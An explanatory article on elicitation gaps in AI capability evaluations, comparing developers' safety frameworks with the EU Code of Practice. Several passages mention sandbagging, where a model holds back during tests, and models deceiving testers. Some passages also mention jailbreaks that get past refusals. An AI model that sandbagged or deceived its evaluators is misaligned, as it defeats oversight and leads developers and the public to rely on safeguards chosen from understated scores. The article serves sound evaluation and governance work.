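# Elicitation gaps between AI developers' capability evaluations and outside demonstrations

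## Capability evaluations, elicitation and safety frameworks

The companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into a computer network on its own. Several companies have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level. Test results depend a good deal on the tester as well as the model. Getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task takes work, called elicitation, and two teams that put different amounts of work into the same model can get very different scores. The difference is called an elicitation gap.

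When outsiders get a higher score from a model than its developer did, the developer may have tested carelessly, in breach of its own policy or the law. Or the outsiders may have had better tools, more time or more money than anyone could reasonably expect a company to devote to one test before a release.

### How a score leads to a safeguard

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model in a particular set-up a set of tasks, score it, and compare the score with a level that the developer fixed in advance. For example, in a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, which human security specialists also use for practice, testers prepare a computer with a known weakness in an isolated environment and hide a short string of text, the flag, where only an intruder could read it. The model gets instructions and a time limit, and its score is the share of tasks in which it returns the flag. Cyber ranges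 are more elaborate tests that imitate a whole network, and the model has to work its way from one machine to the next.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes weaknesses in both capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A model may have seen published solutions to the tasks during training, which inflates its score, and a cyber range without defenders is easier than a real network. Companies therefore run several tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, the safety document that accompanies the model, lists professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, the CVE-Bench benchmark, a cyber range and evaluations by an outside firm, Irregular.

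All of these are stand-ins for real harm, because nobody can find out whether a model would help to attack a power grid by letting it try. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the non-profit Redwood Research, breaks the reasoning into four steps. The developer decides what harm to measure, builds a proxy task that resembles the harm or contains its easier parts, draws out the best performance it can on the proxy, and extrapolates from that performance to the harm. If the developer fails to draw out the model's best performance, the extrapolation starts from a score that is too low.

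A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Companies usually describe it in words. According to the Frontier Model Forum, thresholds for cyber attacks typically cover models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that can run an attack from start to finish without human help. Someone then has to decide which test results would count as "significantly" helping. The Forum advises firms to judge from several tests together, but acknowledges that the right combination of evidence remains unclear.

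Developers also tend to reserve the most expensive tests for models that seem to need them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a sequence that begins by checking whether the new model scores below an older one that the company already considers safe. If that is inconclusive, testers check the model for particular skills that novices lack and would need to do serious harm. They may then simulate large parts of an attack, sometimes with human volunteers. The stages overlap in practice, but a low score on an early, cheaper test can still end the assessment before a more thorough test could reveal a mistake.

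OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the evaluation results for o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. By March 2026, OpenAI was treating a different model as High in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. Developers may also apply safeguards when they are unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the degree of help with biological weapons that this safety level guards against. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities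 advance*, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

A company that takes the o3 route claims that its model cannot do something well enough to reach the threshold. Such inability claims are hard to support, because a model that fails a task in one set-up might succeed in another. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues on this ground that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, since testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly considers current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

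Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluations could in principle support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the threat is deliberate misuse by people. Testers then need to get more out of the model than the attackers they worry about could, which doesn't require finding the model's limit. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, whom they outnumber and probably outperform. The claim therefore depends heavily on which attackers the developer considers realistic, and on the skill, money and access its framework assumes they have. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet even this lower standard.

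### What elicitation consists of

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, and having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. Techniques like these, which improve a model after its main training, are called post-training enhancements. The institute cites research estimating that they help about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computation used for training.

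Many of the gains come from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and a way of organising its work. A language model on its own only produces text, but a scaffold can pass the model's commands to a computer and return the output, which lets the model scan a machine, read an error message and try something else.

The inference budget is the computation a model may use on one task, measured in time, money or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A tester who stops every attempt after ten minutes may record failures on tasks the model would complete if left to run overnight.

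Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A tester might train a model on a few hundred worked hacking exercises and then test it on new ones, since the model could have memorized the answers to the first set. Even then, researchers cannot clearly tell whether the training revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for elicitation in general.

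Refusals can also lower a model's score on capability evaluations. Developers train their public models to turn down harmful requests, so a model that knows how to break into a server may decline to do it, and the scoring software records a failure. A helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, makes a real attempt at the same task. The Frontier Model Forum, which calls these "low-refusal models", explains that developers keep them for testing because even attackers with few resources can get past refusals, either with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) or with basic fine-tuning.

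SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks taken from actual projects, provides an example of an elicitation gap. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model scored 62.2%. The paper attributes such differences to extra tools, extra computation and, often, prior knowledge of the benchmark that the scaffold's designers had built in. The rise that OpenAI reported on capture-the-flag tasks, from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, compares two different models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it is not an elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the term "publication elicitation gap" for cases where academic papers test models or settings that lag behind the best available. It also argues that a capability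 claim without a description of the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

An outside demonstration is a public result, from someone other than the developer, that shows higher capability than the developer reported. For example, a university laboratory might publish recordings of a model solving hacking tasks that the developer had listed as failures.

Elicitation gaps were already a recognised problem by March 2024, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published example guidelines for elicitation. An example from that year is still often cited. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in the original results of a test called CyberSecEval 2. With the scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Neither team belonged to OpenAI,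 the model's developer, so this was a gap between two outside evaluations. The abstract of *The Elicitation Game* mentions numerous cases in which people drew hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The models in these early examples are long out of date, so their percentages don't indicate the size of the gap for a current system.

### An invented case: 20% and 55%

Suppose a developer has a set of 100 hacking tasks, and its framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least half of them. These might include checks on who may use the model for security work and a filter that blocks requests for attack code. (Real thresholds, as noted above, rest on more than one number.) The new model solves 20 tasks. The developer publishes this result, claims that the model falls well short of the threshold, and releases it with ordinary protections. Three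 months later, an outside group runs the same model on the same tasks and reports that it solved 55.

The developer chose its safeguards based on the lower number. If the higher number is more accurate, the public has had access for three months to a model that would have had stronger safeguards under the developer's own rule.

Several explanations would leave the developer without blame:

- The outsiders used methods that nobody had at the time of release. Techniques often improve quickly once a model is public, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones.
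- They spent far more on each task than any realistic attacker would. The Forum's own yardstick for sufficient effort is what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve.
- Their set-up contained help with these particular tasks. The scaffold may have embodied knowledge of the test, fine-tuning may have taught the missing skill, or an agent with a web browser may have found somebody's published solutions.
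- They counted differently, for instance by crediting the model with a success if any one of ten attempts worked. Some of the difference may also be luck.

Developers can prepare for later advances by leaving a safety margin between the measured capability and the threshold. METR (2024) suggested such a margin to allow for later improvements by the developer and by reckless or malicious outsiders. In the invented case, the developer's margin of thirty points was too small to cover the gap of thirty-five.

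Other explanations are damaging:

- The test was faulty. METR lists the sort of thing that goes wrong: software that cuts off half the instructions, a token limit set too low, a crashed run that goes down as a failure. It calls these failures "spurious", and its guidelines tell testers to repair them or count the run as a success.
- The developer tested the public version and took refusals for inability.
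- It had a better scaffold in house, or a stronger version of the model, and did not use it. METR's guidelines call for the highest-performing combination.
- It knew of an easy improvement and left it out. METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of none, and that they do not expect another team to do significantly better.
- At worst, somebody adjusted the model so that it would fail these tasks while it kept most of the underlying skill.

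METR offered its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation, so they are evidence only of what careful testers thought sensible in 2024. METR warns that its procedure for sorting failures can understate a model's capability when testers miss an easily fixed fault, and overstate it when they treat a genuine limitation as a fault. The model may also have held back during the developer's test, a behaviour known as sandbagging, which fits neither list.

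A gap can also have several causes. Suppose that ten of the thirty-five points came from a bug in the developer's software, fifteen from a scaffold that appeared a month after release, and ten from repeated attempts. (Real gains seldom add up so neatly; Gringras and Salahshoor point out that the parts of a set-up interact and can make up for one another.) The developer was careless to miss the bug, but if it had found it, it would have reported 30%, still well under the threshold, and released the model with the same safeguards.

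## What company safety frameworks promise about elicitation

Whether the developer in the invented case broke a promise depends on its framework, and published frameworks differ a good deal in what they promise about elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies contain commitments on capability elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42. xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic and Naver have also published policies but are not on the list. Even among the seven, one company may commit to reaching a particular finding before it releases a model with ordinary safeguards, while another commits only to trying.

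Anthropic's wording is the easiest to trace, because the company keeps its old versions online with the dates on which they took effect.

### Anthropic's elicitation criterion of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements" in order to keep it under the ordinary safeguards of the ASL-2 Standard. Otherwise, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and move to the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. To make its case, the company had to identify the likely threats, run tests, elicit the model's abilities and forecast how far later improvements would raise the scores.

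Anthropic committed to showing that researchers with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get "sufficiently useful results" out of the model. The researchers needed only enough resources to judge from their own results how far an attacker would get, even if the attacker would spend more. For the lower of two thresholds on biological and similar weapons, the assumed attacker had a basic scientific education, money and up to a year to spend, but no initial specialist knowledge. Anthropic aimed to finish the whole assessment within about a month, so the researchers had to infer from a few weeks of their own work what a novice could do in a year. The policy gives no method for doing so. For the higher threshold, the assumed attacker was a state programme with expert teams, which is much harder to imitate.

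Anthropic also promised to test models without safety mechanisms, such as the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, because it assumed that attackers might jailbreak the public model or steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Testing only the public version would break this part of the promise, regardless of what outsiders later found.

At minimum, Anthropic would carry out basic fine-tuning so that the model followed instructions, used tools and refused as little as possible. It would also "consider" how much the model might gain from the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. This is weaker than a commitment to measure the gain, because the wording alone would let a company estimate that a good scaffold would add ten points and report that estimate without building one.

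A separate criterion required testers to check, at the time of the test, that the results reflected the model's capabilities and not a problem with the test design. The software bug in the invented case would count against a developer under this criterion.

The elicitation criterion also applied only to models that went through a comprehensive assessment. A model needed one only if it was notably more capable than the last model assessed this way, or if six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Version 2.2 had no capability threshold for hacking. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation, and promised to do some testing before or after release and to record any salient results. If an outside group had scored 55% with a Claude model on hacking tasks in 2025 after Anthropic had reported 20%, that would not have shown a breach of the elicitation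 criterion, which applied to the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research.

### How the wording changed

The first version of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023, was more specific, and included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

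At the same time, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short of the letter of it. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) records that some evaluations had left out simple elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt) or chain-of-thought prompting (asking it to reason step by step). The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it still counted the omissions as a lapse, without needing an outside group to get a higher score first.

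Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has one sentence on how hard the company will look for danger, which promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and sharing the results. The sentence doesn't mention a realistic attacker, a minimum amount of fine-tuning or the removal of safety training. It mentions capability evaluations only as an example of how the company might investigate.

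Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must document evaluations of capabilities and behaviour, and their results, for each model in scope, with work by external parties "as appropriate". It did not commit to describing the elicitation used to get those results.

The appendices don't restore the old criterion. Appendix B only explains how Anthropic now uses the term ASL. Appendix A, on competitors, repeats the phrase "significant effort". If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment. If the phrase means the same in both places, a company can make a significant effort and still release on schedule.

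The changelog contains no explanation for the removal either. Its entry for the February rewrite refers readers to a separate post, and the entries for the four later updates don't mention elicitation. The requirement to match adversaries still appears in the 2026 document, but only in the changelog's account of October 2024, so it no longer applied to models tested in August 2026.

Anthropic's general reason for loosening its wording is that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which it does not commit to following alone. One of those recommendations comes close to the older standard. Under it, a developer arguing that models will not carry out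 sabotage would probably need a combination of evidence, which might include assessments "demonstrating that AI models lack the ability" to do irreversible damage unnoticed.

The criterion's disappearance from the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't establish that Anthropic has dropped the commitment, which could survive in another document. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and other legal requirements. According to the announcement, the framework covers cyber attacks as well as weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and lays out a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. The announcement does not mention elicitation. Still, anyone who wanted to complain about a hacking evaluation would do better to start with the compliance framework than with the voluntary policy.

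Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has called that framework a weaker alternative to the voluntary policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployments. The blogger thezvi discussed his complaint as part of a longer list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October 2026. The complaint concerns models Anthropic uses internally, so it doesn't settle how hard the company must test a model before releasing it to the public.

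Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains an inability claim of the newer sort. As part of its argument about misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, the company claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. An outsider who drew strong covert capabilities out of one of these models would refute the claim. To show that Anthropic had broken a promise, they would also have to show that it had not made a significant effort to find such capabilities, or that its report was less candid than its policy says it should be.

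### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is more specific about elicitation than Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract. To do this, it uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. It adjusts the effort to the access attackers will have, so a model with public weights, which anyone can retrain, also calls for fine-tuning.

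OpenAI adds that it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, since scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. An outside score above the company's own is therefore consistent with OpenAI's general claims about elicitation. But OpenAI also says that it builds this uncertainty into its assessments, so critics could fairly object if a model scored just under a threshold and the company made no allowance for later gains.

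Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, has a different reference point, the systems that people will later build with the model, whether they are ordinary developers or attackers. The company seeks to give the model suitable scaffolding and other additions so that its tests are more likely to cover that kind of system. Because the framework describes only what the company seeks to do, a missed scaffold would not in itself show that the company had stopped trying.

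Under the 2025 version of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta prepares the model for testing in a way that seeks to account for the tools and scaffolding a particular threat actor might use, limited to tools in the current ecosystem. On that wording, the scaffold in the invented case, which appeared a month after release, would not count against the developer.

METR lists xAI as having a policy on safeguards and on when to halt deployment, but no commitment on elicitation. An outsider who drew much stronger capabilities out of a Grok model than xAI had reported might reasonably argue that the company tested badly, but on METR's reading xAI would not have broken a promise about elicitation. Such lists go out of date when companies revise their policies. METR's inclusion of Anthropic, for example, fits the 2025 version of the company's policy much better than the 2026 version.

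### What an outsider would have to show

In these commitments, a company promises a result, an effort, parity with an attacker, or the use of the best available method, and one framework may contain several of these promises. Proving a breach requires different evidence for each kind.

The easiest promise to test from outside is a promise of a result, in which the company commits to treating a model as below the threshold only if it really is. An outsider needs a sound measurement of the same model on tasks that bear on the same threshold, but does not need to know how many hours the developer spent. In practice, companies qualify such promises. Anthropic's required showing in 2025 made an exception for surprising advances and covered only "widely accessible" enhancements, which a footnote explained as techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom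 infrastructure or confidential information. An outsider who relied on such infrastructure or information would have shown that the model was capable, but not that Anthropic had broken its promise.

A promise of effort is much harder to test, because a higher outside score doesn't show how hard the developer tried. Most of the relevant information, such as the number of attempts, the inference budget and the people assigned to the work, is inside the company. Some of it may appear in a system card or come from staff, who can report possible breaches anonymously under Anthropic's policy. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were right.

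Even complete records may not settle an argument about "significant effort", since people can agree on the number of hours and disagree about whether it was significant. Someone with access to the accounts could at least check whether a developer had met a figure such as 1% of compute. Fixed minimum steps are easier still to check, since Anthropic either fine-tuned the model to reduce refusals or did not.

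If a framework promises to match what a realistic attacker could elicit, outsiders who get a better result have to show that the attackers it names could have done the same, with the skill, money and access it assumes. Two students who reach 55% over a weekend with a public scaffold and a few hundred dollars have a strong case against a developer whose realistic attacker is a novice with a year to spend. A security company that spends six months building its own tools has shown little about novices, though its result might matter for a threshold that concerns state programmes. A company in Anthropic's position in 2025 could not defend itself by pointing out that the outsiders used a model without safety training, because it had told its own testers to assume that attackers could get around the safeguards.

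The developer could still answer that it extrapolated sensibly from its own tests and turned out to be wrong. To rebut this, the outsiders would have to find something in the original results that should have worried the testers. For example, if the model's score was still rising with each increase in the inference budget when the testers stopped because the month was over, the extrapolation was already weak when the developer made it.

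Whether a developer has kept a promise to use the best available method depends largely on when better methods appeared. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR does not present as its own recommendation, has an imaginary developer commit to "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques". It borrows from the EU's Code of Practice, which treats the state of the art as a higher standard than best practice. To prove a breach, an outsider must show that a better method existed when the developer ran its test and that the developer could have used it. This promise is more demanding than a promise to match what an attacker could do, because it does not matter whether a criminal could have afforded the method. A scaffold that outsiders invented after the release is not evidence of a breach. A breach is harder to judge if it involves a method that existed but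 was hard to get, such as a scaffold that another company kept to itself or one whose inventors described it in a paper without releasing the code.

OpenAI's wording combines two standards, parity with attackers and use of the best method, because it says OpenAI uses the best scaffolds available to approximate what attackers could extract. A critic could argue that OpenAI fell short of either standard. The word "approximate" gives OpenAI some room to defend itself on parity, but it has less room on method if a well-known scaffold would plainly have done better.

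If the developer in the invented case had promised to use the best available method, the scaffold that appeared after release would not count. The bug and the repeated attempts would still account for ten points each, so a proper test would have given about 40%. The developer would have broken its promise even though that score is under its threshold of half. Under a result promise with Anthropic's exception for surprising advances, the outcome depends on whether the scaffold was a surprising advance. If it was an ordinary improvement of the kind that appears every few months, the model could reach the threshold and the developer was wrong to conclude otherwise.

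If a framework promises to match what attackers could elicit, the repeated attempts need a closer look, because retrying has almost no downside on a practice machine, while a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders. A promise of effort is the hardest for outsiders to show was broken. The bug and the single attempts suggest that the testers were in a hurry, but if the framework requires only "significant effort", the developer can point to everything else it did.

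### Which version applies

Developers revise their frameworks, and an outside demonstration may come months after the test it calls into question, so the fairest approach is to judge each of a company's actions by the version in force at the time. Anthropic's policies support this, since each has an effective date and the company commits to publishing changes with a record of the differences. Anthropic also judged itself this way in its 2024 review, reporting that its latest evaluations had finished three days late under the old three-month interval, although the new policy had just extended the interval to six months.

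Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the dates matter. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic published its determination that the model did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced version 2.2 two weeks later. If an outside group showed today that Opus 4.6 could do such work, it would have to judge the determination against version 2.2, which still required Anthropic to demonstrate that researchers could not elicit the ability, rather than against the looser wording of July 2026.

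The newer version would still apply to what Anthropic did afterwards. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model publicly available on a given date, including older ones. If Opus 4.6 was still available when the company prepared a later report, Anthropic had to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk then too. A critic could therefore have two complaints about the same model, and the first might succeed even if the second failed.

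It is harder to tell which version of a policy applies when the policy changes between a test and the model's release. Suppose a company tests a model in early February, under a version that requires fine-tuning, and releases it in March, under a version that does not. The old version governs the test, so skipping fine-tuning in February would be a breach. The new version determines whether the company can rely on that test to release the model. Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a transitional rule for this situation.

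Anthropic's rules on giving notice of policy changes are also slightly different now. In 2025 the company promised to update the public policy before any changes took effect. In 2026 it promises to share the new version on or before its effective date. Anthropic could therefore publish looser wording and rely on it the same day without breaking this rule, though the changelog would let anyone see the change.

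Critics must identify the right document as well as the right version. Anthropic now has both a voluntary policy and a compliance framework, and OpenAI has both the Preparedness Framework and a 2026 Frontier Governance Framework.

The company usually interprets unclear wording itself. Under version 2.2, when the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and try to clarify the wording in the next update. Under version 3.4, the officer still decides how to interpret the policy. Outsiders can argue publicly that "realistic attackers" or "significant effort" must mean more than the company thinks, but neither version gives them the power to decide.

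## What the EU Code of Practice and US state laws require

A developer may be the final judge of what its own policy means, but public authorities can judge whether it has met its obligations under the EU's AI Act and a few US state laws. Some of these obligations concern testing. The only detailed public rule on elicitation is Appendix 3.2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

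Independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects such companies to test their models. The chapter requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code therefore covers hacking tests, which Anthropic's 2025 elicitation criterion did not.

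### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Companies that sign the chapter must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix gives examples such as adapting the inference budget, rate limits, scaffold and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

Signatories must also, at a minimum, match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the harm in question. This standard is close to the realistic attacker in the company frameworks and has the same weakness, because the signatory writes the scenarios that determine which attackers are relevant. The Code requires only that the number and detail of these scenarios be appropriate. A company that imagines a lone novice has less to match than one that imagines a well-funded criminal group. The Code gives figures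 for one kind of attacker, a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, but it uses them for protecting models against theft and gives no comparable figures for elicitation.

The other minimum is to match how people are expected to use the model, for instance by testing it with equivalent scaffolds and tools. The company has to consider the products it is planning for the model, and also existing products built around similar models, if it knows of them and can't exclude a similar use. For example, if rival models already run inside popular coding tools that execute commands on a user's computer, a company would probably fall short by testing its new model only in a chat window, even if it sells only a chatbot and has no plans for a coding tool. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a similar reference point, but under it the company only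 seeks to provide suitable scaffolding.

The natural reading of "at least" is that these minimums do not limit what the general standard requires. Under that reading, a signatory that matched a novice attacker but ignored a better technique it could have used would still fail to use state-of-the-art elicitation, even though it would have kept a promise only to match attackers.

A signatory could reply that the Code also calls for assessments in proportion to the risk. One of its recitals, the introductory statements that guide interpretation, allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out systemic risk. That might justify a quick test of a model far weaker than its predecessors, but it helps much less with a model near a threshold, where Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations have trouble ruling anything out.

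Appendix 3.2 applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the EU market and repeat after certain material changes. Signatories also run lighter, often automated tests at other times, which do not have to meet the appendix's requirements. If an outsider beat the score from one of these lighter tests, that would not show a breach of Appendix 3.2 unless the company had relied on the score in its full assessment.

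### "Beyond best practice"

The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. A developer therefore cannot defend its elicitation just by showing that its competitors do the same. If every large company stopped its hacking tests after the same number of tokens, and published research showed that scores kept rising well past that limit, the limit might count as best practice but would be hard to call the state of the art.

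The definition leaves unclear how to treat methods that exist but are hard to get, such as another company's private scaffold. The Code's recitals mention the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but don't require it. Research papers also pose a problem, because a technique that one university team has tried on one small model may be at the forefront of research but unreliable on a much larger model.

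The definition of "state of the art" also doesn't set a date, although the sensible reading is that it means the forefront at the time the company tested. Courts have had to settle similar questions in product liability cases, where the phrase has a longer history. The Code's definition of elicitation suggests another limit. It describes technical work that helps testers measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", which seems to leave out results that only an extraordinary effort could produce.

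A company framework leaves these questions to an officer of the company, but signatories to the Code accept that they should interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. They also accept that their interpretation should follow guidance from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

### Staff, time and access under Appendix 3.4

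Appendix 3.4 covers the people who run the tests and what they need. Much of it is easier to check than a standard like "state of the art".

Testers must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Where appropriate, they also get access to the model's internal workings and its chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The team as a whole must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The Code suggests a doctorate, three years of relevant work or the development of a widely used evaluation method as evidence of either.

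The computing budget must allow for sufficiently long runs, several runs in parallel and repeat runs. The engineering budget must allow staff to inspect the results and fix software bugs or refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". These are among the spurious failures that METR warned about in 2024, and signatories must look for them. But the Code describes the budgets only as "adequate" and sets no figure comparable to the 1% of compute that Anthropic promised in 2023 to devote to elicitation.

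The Code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is four working weeks, close to the month or so that Anthropic allowed in 2025 for its whole assessment. The period covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results, so it may leave only a week or two for elicitation. The Code gives the figure as an example, so 15 days may be enough to repeat a familiar test, and 20 may be too few for a new and difficult one.

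Independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well, with access, time and resources on the same terms. A signatory can skip this if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one that has been through the process, or if it looked early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of the model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. If the evaluators follow certain rules, signatories may not retaliate against them for what they publish. Signatories also normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Some outside demonstrations could therefore come from evaluators whom the developer gave access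 to a version the public cannot get.

Under the Code, the invented case has much the same result as under a promise to use the best available method, except that the software bug is harder to excuse because Appendix 3.4 requires a budget for finding such errors. The Code has separate requirements for later advances. Developers must include a safety margin, and they must send the AI Office an updated report when their reasons for releasing the model no longer hold.

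### What signing does

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used other methods. According to the Code's objectives, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

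Although breaching the Code is not an offence in itself, a signatory that ignores Appendix 3.2 loses its easiest way of showing that it met Article 55 and would have to show this by other means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that have not signed the Code also have to show compliance by other means.

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter contains a commitment on elicitation, which METR did not find in xAI's own policy, so critics of xAI's testing can cite the chapter.

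Meta declined to sign the Code, citing concerns about AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A critic of Meta's testing would therefore have to argue from Article 55 and Meta's own framework. The AI Office might still use the Code for comparison, though Meta could answer that it never agreed to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) already compares the requirements of Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers reported about their elicitation. The eight include Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and the Commission lists none of these four as signatories.

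### Enforcement in the EU

The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market, enforcement begins only in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both released in spring 2025, fall into this second group, so someone who found an elicitation gap in either of them today could ask little of the AI Office yet.

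Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Office's power to evaluate models itself matters most for elicitation. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can do this when the company's information is insufficient. If the Office used a better scaffold on the same model, it could find an elicitation gap itself and ask for the developer's records to find out why. Signatories have agreed to keep descriptions of their evaluations, and their reasons for choosing particular methods, so that the Office can request them. How well this works depends on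 whether the Office has people who can elicit as skilfully as the companies do. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts' views on embedded evaluations of these models.

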